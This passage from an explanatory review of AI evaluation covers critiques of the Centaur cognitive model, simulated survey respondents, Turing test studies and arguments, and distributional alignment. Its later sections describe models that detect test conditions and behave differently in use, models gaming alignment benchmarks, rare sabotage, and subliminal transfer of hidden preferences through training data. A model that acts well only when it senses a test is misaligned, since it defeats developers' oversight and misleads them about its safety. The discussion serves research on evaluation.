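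Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting choices but adapted more realistically. The choices the models had to predict came from a Rescorla-Wagner model, not from people, so the test doesn't directly compare Centaur with human players.

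A second test did use human data. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free turns. They explore more with six turns left, because they can still use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect when Centaur played the task itself. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, players have to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them.

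Binz and colleagues had already run Centaur alone on the horizon task. It earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and they report a similar level of deliberate exploration. The average score is compatible with Namazova and colleagues' finding, since a player can earn about as many points as people do with a different pattern of choices. The two teams' findings about exploration conflict, though their use of different statistics may explain some of the disagreement.

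*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) takes a more favourable view, describing data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but it adds that researchers must keep checking such simulators against new human data. Given the card-sorting result, that check matters most for the unfamiliar experiments where a simulator would save the most work.

### Prediction without a mechanism

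Even perfect predictions would not satisfy some of Centaur's critics. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, such as how memories fade or how rewards change later choices. The Rescorla-Wagner model includes such a mechanism, and researchers can reject it if people's choices don't change as it predicts. But if Centaur had predicted badly, researchers would not know whether to blame the data, the training method, the transformer or some of its 70 billion parameters, so the failure would not have refuted any idea about the mind.

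They also argue that the same method could fit behaviour no person shows. A serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but a transformer trained on records of such people would probably learn to predict them. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that Centaur, as trained, is better at predicting people, but not that human psychology limits what the method can learn.

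Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested some of those limits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that predicting behaviour successfully does not imply explaining it successfully. The digit test also matters to someone who cares only about prediction, because it counts against the claim that Centaur can predict behaviour in *any* situation described in words.

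In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the inference from human-level performance to human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but the aeroplane's engines don't explain how the bird flies. The researchers tested the inference with the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Other language models, which had no special training on the task but could look up information about its structure, fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

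Their experiments also address Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur's activations predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without task-specific training also agreed closely with brain activity. Orr and colleagues suggest this is because the brain and the model both contain information about the same task. As with a successful probe, such a correlation doesn't show how either system uses the information.

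These objections are strong against the claim that Centaur thinks like a person, but weaker against the published paper, which presents the model as a step towards a theory. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the authors toned down their claim before publication, but deny that this approach leads to a theory at all.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, set out what researchers would need to do to get from a good fit to an explanation. Their framework, from August 2026, has four stages:

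1. Adapt the task so that the model and people face equivalent problems. Orr and colleagues complain that Centaur falls short here, because people saw colours on a screen while the model received the words "colour1" and "colour2". Nobody had given people the text version to see whether they behaved the same way.
2. State how the model's output corresponds to a human measurement. Binz and colleagues assumed, for example, that people respond more slowly when Centaur's probabilities are more evenly spread, and this helped predict nearly four million response times.
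3. Compare the model with people on the conditions that distinguish rival theories, not only on average. The horizon effect is one such condition.
4. Compare different models, or versions of the same model with parts removed, to find out which features are necessary for the match.

Oh and Gobet's experiments with placeholders belong to the fourth stage. A single model's fit shows only that such a fit is possible, but a comparison can show what the fit depends on.

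### What a good fit is useful for

A good predictor can measure how predictable people's choices are without explaining them. No model's expected loss can be lower than the entropy of the choices it predicts. Centaur's loss of 0.44 nats is therefore an upper limit, apart from sampling error, on the entropy of people's choices in these experiments given the whole transcript so far. A theory with a loss of 0.56 on the same choices has room to improve by at least 0.12 nats, and that part of its loss can't be attributed to human randomness.

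The limit may be close to the true value. Oh and Gobet found that models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101, and that their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. They averaged over tasks, so these figures aren't comparable with 0.44. If making a model over 20 times larger hardly helps, there may be little left to predict. However, all the models learned in the same way and might have missed the same patterns. On 18 experiments outside the training data, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, so a model's score on those experiments is a much poorer guide to what is achievable.

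Researchers can also use a predictor to find where a theory goes wrong. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively.

1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties.
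2. They turned this into a mathematical model. It fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur, with scores of 181.7 and 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better.
3. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
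4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The score improved to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the two least reliable experts like product B. The strict rule always favours B, by two ratings to one. The final model weights both strategies equally and gives A a score of 1 and B about 1.19, so it predicts that people will be divided. People can understand this model and test it on new choices. Centaur showed which choices still needed an explanation but did not provide one.

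### Simulated survey respondents

Pollsters and social scientists have also used language models to simulate people's opinions. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews this work for a company that builds such simulations. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of real people's backgrounds and asked it to answer as they would. The answers reproduced the distribution of opinions in many subgroups, a match the researchers called "algorithmic fidelity". They compared groups and did not check whether each simulated person agreed with the real one.

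Later studies did check individuals. One built simulated "twins" of real survey participants, which had an accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. But the twins' answers varied much less than people's. In a follow-up with new questions, the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.20. Many regression coefficients, which measure how one answer or trait relates to another, differed in size or even sign when researchers calculated them from the twins.

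A high accuracy score is compatible with these failures because of how the measure works. If the predictions for $N$ answers are off by $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_N$ points, on a scale whose ends are $R$ points apart, the score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N R}$$

Suppose half of the participants answer 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the other half answer 4. A program that answers 3 for everyone is off by one point each time and scores 0.75. Its answers have the right average, but they don't vary and don't show which participants answered 2 and which answered 4.

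Getting the variation right as well would still not be enough. Suppose a survey asks 600 people whether they support a new tram line, a higher local tax and a ban on cars in the town centre, and a simulator produces 600 responses of its own.

| Answers to the three questions | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | 240 | 0 |
| No to all three | 240 | 0 |
| Each of the six mixed combinations | 20 | 100 |

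In both populations, exactly half say yes to each question, so the averages and variances match. But the correlation between any two questions is 0.73 among the real people and −0.33 among the simulated ones. Of the real people who want the tram, 87% also accept the tax, compared with 33% of the simulated ones. A council that checked only the totals would think the simulation was perfect and wrongly conclude from it that most of the tram's supporters reject the tax.

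Adding personal details to the prompt may not fix this. In their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues gave models information such as participants' age, education and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions of individual behaviour was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, or practically nothing. They also found that post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models did, and that the gap was wider in newer generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. (They call this a loss of "behavioural alignment", which means only that the models resemble people less, not that they are less likely to act as their developers intend.)

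Base models may therefore be a better basis for simulating people than the assistants most researchers use. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the tuned models predicted human replies much less well than their own. The base models' replies were also more varied, though they sometimes strayed from the conversation. The experiment measured how people talk, so it doesn't show whether a base model would also reproduce which opinions go together.

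## The Turing test and the machine that looks up its answers

Researchers compared Centaur with people by calculating a loss. In a Turing test, a person instead chats with a machine and a human and decides which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and in 2025 two researchers reported that a language model had passed a standard version. By then, philosophers had argued for decades about whether passing would show that a machine can think.

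### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person.

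Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for something like thinking, but not necessary. A thinking machine might fail because it was bad at pretending to be a person, just as slow and inaccurate arithmetic would soon expose a person pretending to be a machine. He predicted that in about 50 years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 radio interview in which he added that juries should judge many times and sometimes meet a real person, so that they couldn't just say "machine" every time.

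Many people read Turing's proposal as behaviourism, the view that thinking is nothing more than behaving in certain ways. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, considers it simply scientific, because it assumes only that thinking has observable effects. On that reading, passing the test is evidence of thinking, and one can ask how strong the evidence is.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment with 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from the online platform Prolific. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, in two windows, for up to five minutes. The judge then said which was the human, how confident they were, and why. Half of the 1,023 games had eight messages or fewer.

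The four machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for keywords and returns stock replies. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA may reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also had a persona to adopt, that of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. The persona prompt told them to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and mostly write fewer than five words. It also told them not to know too much or try too hard. A program delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. This is how often judges picked the machine as the human:

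| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%. This standard is easier to meet in a small study, because chance could explain a larger gap. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 met it on Prolific, with a rate of 42% over 76 games, but not among the students. The judges' success against ELIZA shows that they weren't just guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5's rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, which is a much harder standard to meet.

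But the 73% rate also shows that GPT-4.5's messages differed detectably from people's. Anyone who knew that the judges tended to mistake GPT-4.5 for the human could reverse their verdicts and find the human 73% of the time. The judges responded to a real difference but misread it. One thought that GPT-4.5 had "human vibes" and that the real person had "human imitation vibes". A distinguisher of the kind in Cao and Vempala's theorem only has to respond differently to the two sources, so consistently wrong judges are as useful as consistently right ones.

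Earlier tests were easier for the machine because the judge talked to only one partner at a time and had nobody to compare it with. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that in such a test, judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a similar prompt, which had GPT-4 play a young person who wrote briefly, used slang and sometimes misspelled words, and its rate rose to 54%. In tests where judges talked to a human and a machine together, they had caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

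### Seeming human and being able

The persona prompt didn't change GPT-4.5's parameters, but it doubled the rate at which judges picked the model as the human. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write code and answer exam questions, while ELIZA can only rearrange keywords. A low score in this test is therefore poor evidence that a machine lacks ability.

The judges' methods help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons for their verdicts were about style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

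Judges tended to be most accurate when they said something bizarre to see what would happen, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also did well when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. To pass the test, a model that could settle open problems in mathematics, as some did in 2026, would have to hide that ability.

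Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. They argue that simple tricks don't explain the whole result, because a model has to seem more human than the real person the judge is also talking to. This is plausible, since ELIZA runs entirely on tricks and judges caught it 77% of the time. To pass, GPT-4.5 had to follow a conversation on whatever subject the judge chose. But that is much less than the general ability Turing had in mind, and most judges didn't test for more.

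A tougher test might show more. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for accuracy. Dennett argued in 1985 that the test is strong enough if judges may ask anything and make full use of that freedom. Explaining why a joke is funny, for example, can draw on knowledge of language, people and the world. On this view, a machine that passed such a test could almost certainly do countless other intelligent things.

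### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even a perfect performance would not settle the matter. His target is the idea that to be intelligent is to be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He chose this version because it doesn't depend on judges, who are easily fooled by programs like ELIZA. It also covers people who could reply sensibly but don't, perhaps because they are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. He then describes a machine that has the ability but no intelligence:

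1. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different conversations. The number is enormous, but in principle one could list them all.
2. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
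4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in the same way.

The machine will reply sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, and a longer list would let it last for a day or a year. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and typed it in. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Spectators may think the man is a genius until they learn how he does it.

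Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He claims only that some methods, such as looking up stored replies, are too simple to count as intelligent, not that a machine has to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose minds work quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

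The clock and pizza networks are real systems that give the same answers by different methods, but neither method is as crude as a lookup table. Block's example is more extreme because a trivial process produces behaviour as rich as a person's.

### How large the table would be

The obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. Shannon's experiments put the entropy of English at around one bit per character, which means that there are roughly $2^n$ plausible texts of $n$ characters. A conversation of 3,000 characters, or about 600 words, could therefore go in about

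$$2^{3000} \approx 10^{903}$$

ways. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to store some $10^{823}$ conversations. Using Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits per character brings the number of conversations down to $10^{542}$, which doesn't help.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this reply into an argument about evidence. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing a Turing test can't strictly prove intelligence. But he argues that passing can show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine has a general ability to reply sensibly and isn't looking up its replies in a table.

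The first part works like an opinion poll. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning. A tester picks $k$ of them at random, and the machine passes if it handles more than three quarters. The probability that it passes by luck is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

The probability is about 1 in 500 with 100 tests and about 1 in $10^{27}$ with 1,000. The tester can therefore draw conclusions about questions they didn't ask.

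The second part uses physics. A table that covers most possible conversations has to grow exponentially with their length, so the longest conversation it can handle grows only with the logarithm of its storage:

$$\text{longest conversation} \approx \frac{\log_2(\text{bits of storage})}{\text{bits of conversation per second}}$$

Conversation at an ordinary speaking rate of 200 words a minute, with five bits per word, carries about 17 bits per second. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation various lookup tables could sustain.

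| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, at one bit per smallest meaningful volume | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but close enough for a signal to arrive during the test | 27 seconds |
| The same density, in a ball the size of the Earth | 25 seconds |
| A ball with a radius of one mile, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The results hardly depend on how much information we assume the universe can hold. In the 2007 paper, Shieber notes that even if it could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, a lookup table would run out of room after about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

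Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each. By the same formula, a lookup table of that size would cover about 43 characters of conversation, or eight or nine words. Llama kept up whole conversations with judges who could type anything they liked, so it can't have been looking up stored replies to everything they might say. It must have some more compact way of producing replies to sentences it has never seen.

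That still leaves many possibilities, some of them shallow. Shieber's calculation assumes that testers choose their questions at random from everything a person might say, but Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. Block also suggested a hybrid machine that combines a modest table with tricks like ELIZA's. People misread questions, get bored and change the subject, so the hybrid wouldn't have to be perfect to do as well as a person. It would be most convincing in short, casual conversations like those in the experiment.

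### What each side is left with

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He estimated that a one-hour test would allow $10^{1500}$ conversations, but argued that this doesn't matter, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes the claim that being intelligent *means* being able to reply sensibly, even if nobody could build it. He added that the machine might even be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, any region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

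One could repair the definition by adding that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an exponentially large memory. Dennett suggested this kind of repair in response to an early version of Block's paper. Block replies that this concedes his point, because a limit on memory is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber agrees but points out that a tester can check the condition from outside. If a machine of known size passes a long enough test, it must meet the condition.

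Block's and Shieber's positions are compatible. Block has shown that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour, but his argument gives no reason to suspect that a particular chatbot is a lookup table. Shieber has shown that a long and varied test can rule out the lookup table, but not every other unintelligent way of passing. He says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument might succeed.

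Block sketched another candidate, a computer that works out what you would say by simulating every particle in your body. It doesn't need a bigger memory for a longer conversation, so Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude it. Block thought it arguably wasn't intelligent, since it would be calculating the paths of particles rather than thinking about the question. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the simulation would reproduce everything that happens in your brain as you think. Block extended the point to a robot that works from a description of your psychology, but according to Shieber, Block later said this claim went too far.

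For a real model, then, the useful question is which compact method it uses. The size of the table rules out pure lookup, and conversation can rule out some other methods, but choosing among the rest usually requires examining the model's internals.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Block's machine has no intelligence because its method is too simple. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller instead questioned what a system can learn from text alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other.

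The octopus cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. The small talk goes well. Then the islander at the other end meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Because text contains only the expressions, they conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning.

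The story makes two claims. The first is that the octopus will fail when the conversation turns to something new. This prediction about behaviour depends on what the octopus has read. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, having trained on far more text than two islanders could produce, including many descriptions of bears and sticks. The second claim is that the octopus doesn't understand even the small talk it handles well. Like Block's claim about his machine, this doesn't depend on how good the replies are, so better chatbots can't refute it.

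Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to this kind of scepticism in 2022. They argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. Most people have never seen Neptune, for example, but they know that it is a planet, that it orbits the sun and that it is very far away. The word "unicorn" has a meaning even though nobody has ever seen one. If these relations are a large part of meaning, a model could learn that part from text. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers need to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to find out whether it has learned this, because its training data and objective aren't enough to tell.

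Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, make a similar point about grammar. They argue that language models can represent more than the strings of words they train on. Many linguists infer from this training that models can't, which Futrell and Mahowald compare to saying that children can only represent sounds because they learn language from sounds. They cite experiments that found grammatical structure inside models and showed that changing it affects the output.

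The random-walk taxi model illustrates what Piantadosi and Hill's reply can and can't establish. Like the octopus, it had only strings of symbols to learn from, yet it learned the map of its small world. It represents nearly every intersection and uses those representations to choose its turns. But in a mirror image of Manhattan where people called east "west" and west "east", taxi routes would produce exactly the same strings. The same model would fit both cities equally well, and nothing inside it would make it a map of one rather than the other.

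Bender and Koller could say that this missing connection is what they mean by "meaning". A defender of conceptual role could answer that the connection comes from the people who wrote the text, just as most of us rely on astronomers to connect "Neptune" to a planet. The two sides can agree on everything inside the model and still disagree about whether the model needs a connection of its own. The argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone, and many current models also train on images.

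## Good behaviour in tests and what it shows about alignment

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how the model will act, whatever philosophers conclude about what it means by its words. Researchers use "alignment" to describe how a model acts, but some also use it for how closely a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a human population. A model can be well aligned in one sense and badly aligned in the other.

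### Matching the spread of opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into a test for language models. The questions have no correct answers, so a model scores well if its distribution over the options is close to that of the people surveyed. Some post-trained models from that period gave answers that reflected little more than the dominant view of certain groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, gave answers approving of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

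One way to measure the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions:

$$V(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |p(x) - q(x)|$$

If 60% of a group approves of a president and the model answers "approve" 99% of the time, the distance between the two distributions is 0.39. A perfect match has a distance of zero, and researchers now call such a match distributional alignment.

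The result depends on how researchers get a distribution out of the model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers a survey many times, each time as a different participant, and researchers add up the answers. They can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), these stated percentages resemble human opinion more closely than the model's own answer probabilities, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. But the probabilities reflect the answer the model itself would give. A model may therefore describe a public disagreement accurately and still take the same side every time.

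It also matters whose opinions the researchers choose. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which models came closest to public opinion in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and matched it least well in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

Even a perfect match with the right population would not make a model well behaved. Suppose 15% of people in a survey would object to a neighbour of another religion. A model that matches them perfectly also objects 15% of the time, and it repeats false beliefs as often as people hold them. This is useful to a pollster simulating public opinion, but a tenant would not want it from a program that screens rental applications. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) allows for a different target, such as an ideal of fairness. Someone then has to choose the ideal,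 and a high score no longer means that the model resembles people.

### What a run of clean tests rules out

To find out whether a model will act well, developers mostly give it tasks and watch what it does. Start with the most favourable case, in which they draw the test tasks at random from real use and the model can't tell a test from a real request. If a fault occurs with probability $r$ on each use, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

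$$(1 - r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. If people use the model a million times a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

The same formula gives the highest fault rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% and solving for $r$ gives approximately

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

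because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. With no failures in 10,000 tests, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows for 300 failures a day in a million uses. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean tests.

A limit of 3 in 10,000 may be good enough for rude replies, but it is much less reassuring for rare acts that could do great damage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. This is good evidence that the models don't routinely do so in situations like those tested, but the number of trials limits what it shows about rare sabotage.

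### When a model can tell that it is in a test

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the fault is as common in tests as in use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines what happens when a model can respond to signs that it is being tested.

Let $H_E$ be the finite set of interactions that a test can produce. Let $z$ be anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the model specifies the probability of each action $a$, given the interaction so far, $h$, and the signal:

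$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$$

Two hypotheses can agree on every interaction in $H_E$, under any signal that occurs in the test, but differ elsewhere. For example, the model might always behave well, or it might behave well only when signs of a test are present. Every test interaction, and any score calculated from those interactions, has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no such test can favour one over the other. A clean result identifies only a class of policies that behave alike in the test.

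Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always mark the bridge. In use, they are there only half of the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut if it detects few guardrails. These are their failures in 100,000 attempts:

| Agent | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 9 | 24 |
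| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 8 | 48,381 |

Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to behave this way, so the example illustrates the problem but is not evidence that real models have it.

A further experiment shows that a language model can learn such a switch. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to output "REFUSE" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" when they announced real use. On new prompts it chose the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it chose the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in two thirds of them. Santos-Grueiro subtracts 15.9% from 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 0.84 for evaluation instructions, but the 15.9% also includes the reworded instructions for real use. For evaluation instructions alone, the model was right in 458 of 1,440 cases,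 or 32%, so the gap is 0.68. Either way, a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed that something was wrong. Varied tests can expose a crude switch like this one, but not every possible switch.

### How much this adds to the problem of induction

No finite set of observations logically settles what will happen in unobserved cases. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and it applies to bridges and medicines as well as to language models. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is close to a restatement of it. One of the theorem's assumptions is that two hypotheses agree in the test and differ elsewhere, and the conclusion would follow from that even if the model did not detect that it was in a test. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a proof that alignment is always unverifiable.

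The test signal matters in practice, though, because it undermines the usual way of dealing with induction. Drug researchers sample patients at random, and a larger trial gives a tighter limit on the rate of side effects. A pill can't detect that it is in a trial, but if a model can detect that it is being tested, its rate of bad behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its rate in use. More tests of the same kind don't fix this.

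Hiding the signs of a test does help. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}$$

Here $V$ is the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings, and $I(Z;R)$ is the information that the signal $Z$ carries about the setting $R$, assuming the two settings are equally likely. A cue that identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time carries 0.005 nats, so the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most about ten percentage points between the two settings.

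Good behaviour in tests is a weak guarantee against rare faults. Suppose a cue, such as access to a real bank account, appears in one in every 1,000 real uses and in no test. The cue carries only about 0.0003 nats of information about whether the model is being tested. But a model that misbehaves whenever the cue appears will pass every test and fail in one of every 1,000 real uses.

### Whether knowing the training helps

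Two hypotheses that fit the test results equally well need not be equally probable. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is sound, a 25% chance that it has a fault the tests would reveal, and a 5% chance that it has a fault that appears only outside tests. A clean result rules out the second possibility and raises the chance that the model is sound to 93%, but a sound model is still 14 times as likely as a hidden fault, as it was before testing. To change that ratio, the developer needs another kind of evidence, which might come from how the model was made. For example, someone who knew that the taxi models were trained on shortest-path routes could have predicted that they would have trouble with detours.

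Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence of this kind in arguing that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It makes four supporting claims. One is that the specific training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The others draw on experience with training processes that researchers deliberately made adversarial, on earlier models, and on an assessment of the current ones. The report states its overall conclusion with more confidence than any of the four claims. That is reasonable if the claims would fail for different reasons, but much less so if a single oversight could undermine them all.

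Training can also make hidden faults more likely. If developers reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those situations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

Nor can developers always predict what a model will learn by reading its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

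1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They found that the teacher and student had to share a base model. In an open-weight Qwen model, the effect appeared for only four of the animals they tried.

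Nief and colleagues got preferences for more animals to carry over, but found that the effect depends on details of the training. As with Centaur, they used LoRA, which trains only small add-ons. A setting called the rank determines the add-ons' size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It didn't occur in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the instructions before each prompt, which identified the Qwen model as either Qwen or ChatGPT. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After it was trained on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the shares were as follows.

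| Name in training | Name in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | No instructions | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The last two rows describe the same students. A tester who addressed the rank 8 student as Qwen would find almost no interest in wolves, although it mentioned them in nearly every answer when addressed as ChatGPT. Nobody designed this dependence on the name. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits dependably, which makes it less alarming. But it is still a counterexample to the idea that models can only learn harmless things from harmless-looking data. Knowing where the data came from would have helped, since a list of numbers looks more suspicious once you know it came from a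 wolf-loving teacher.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

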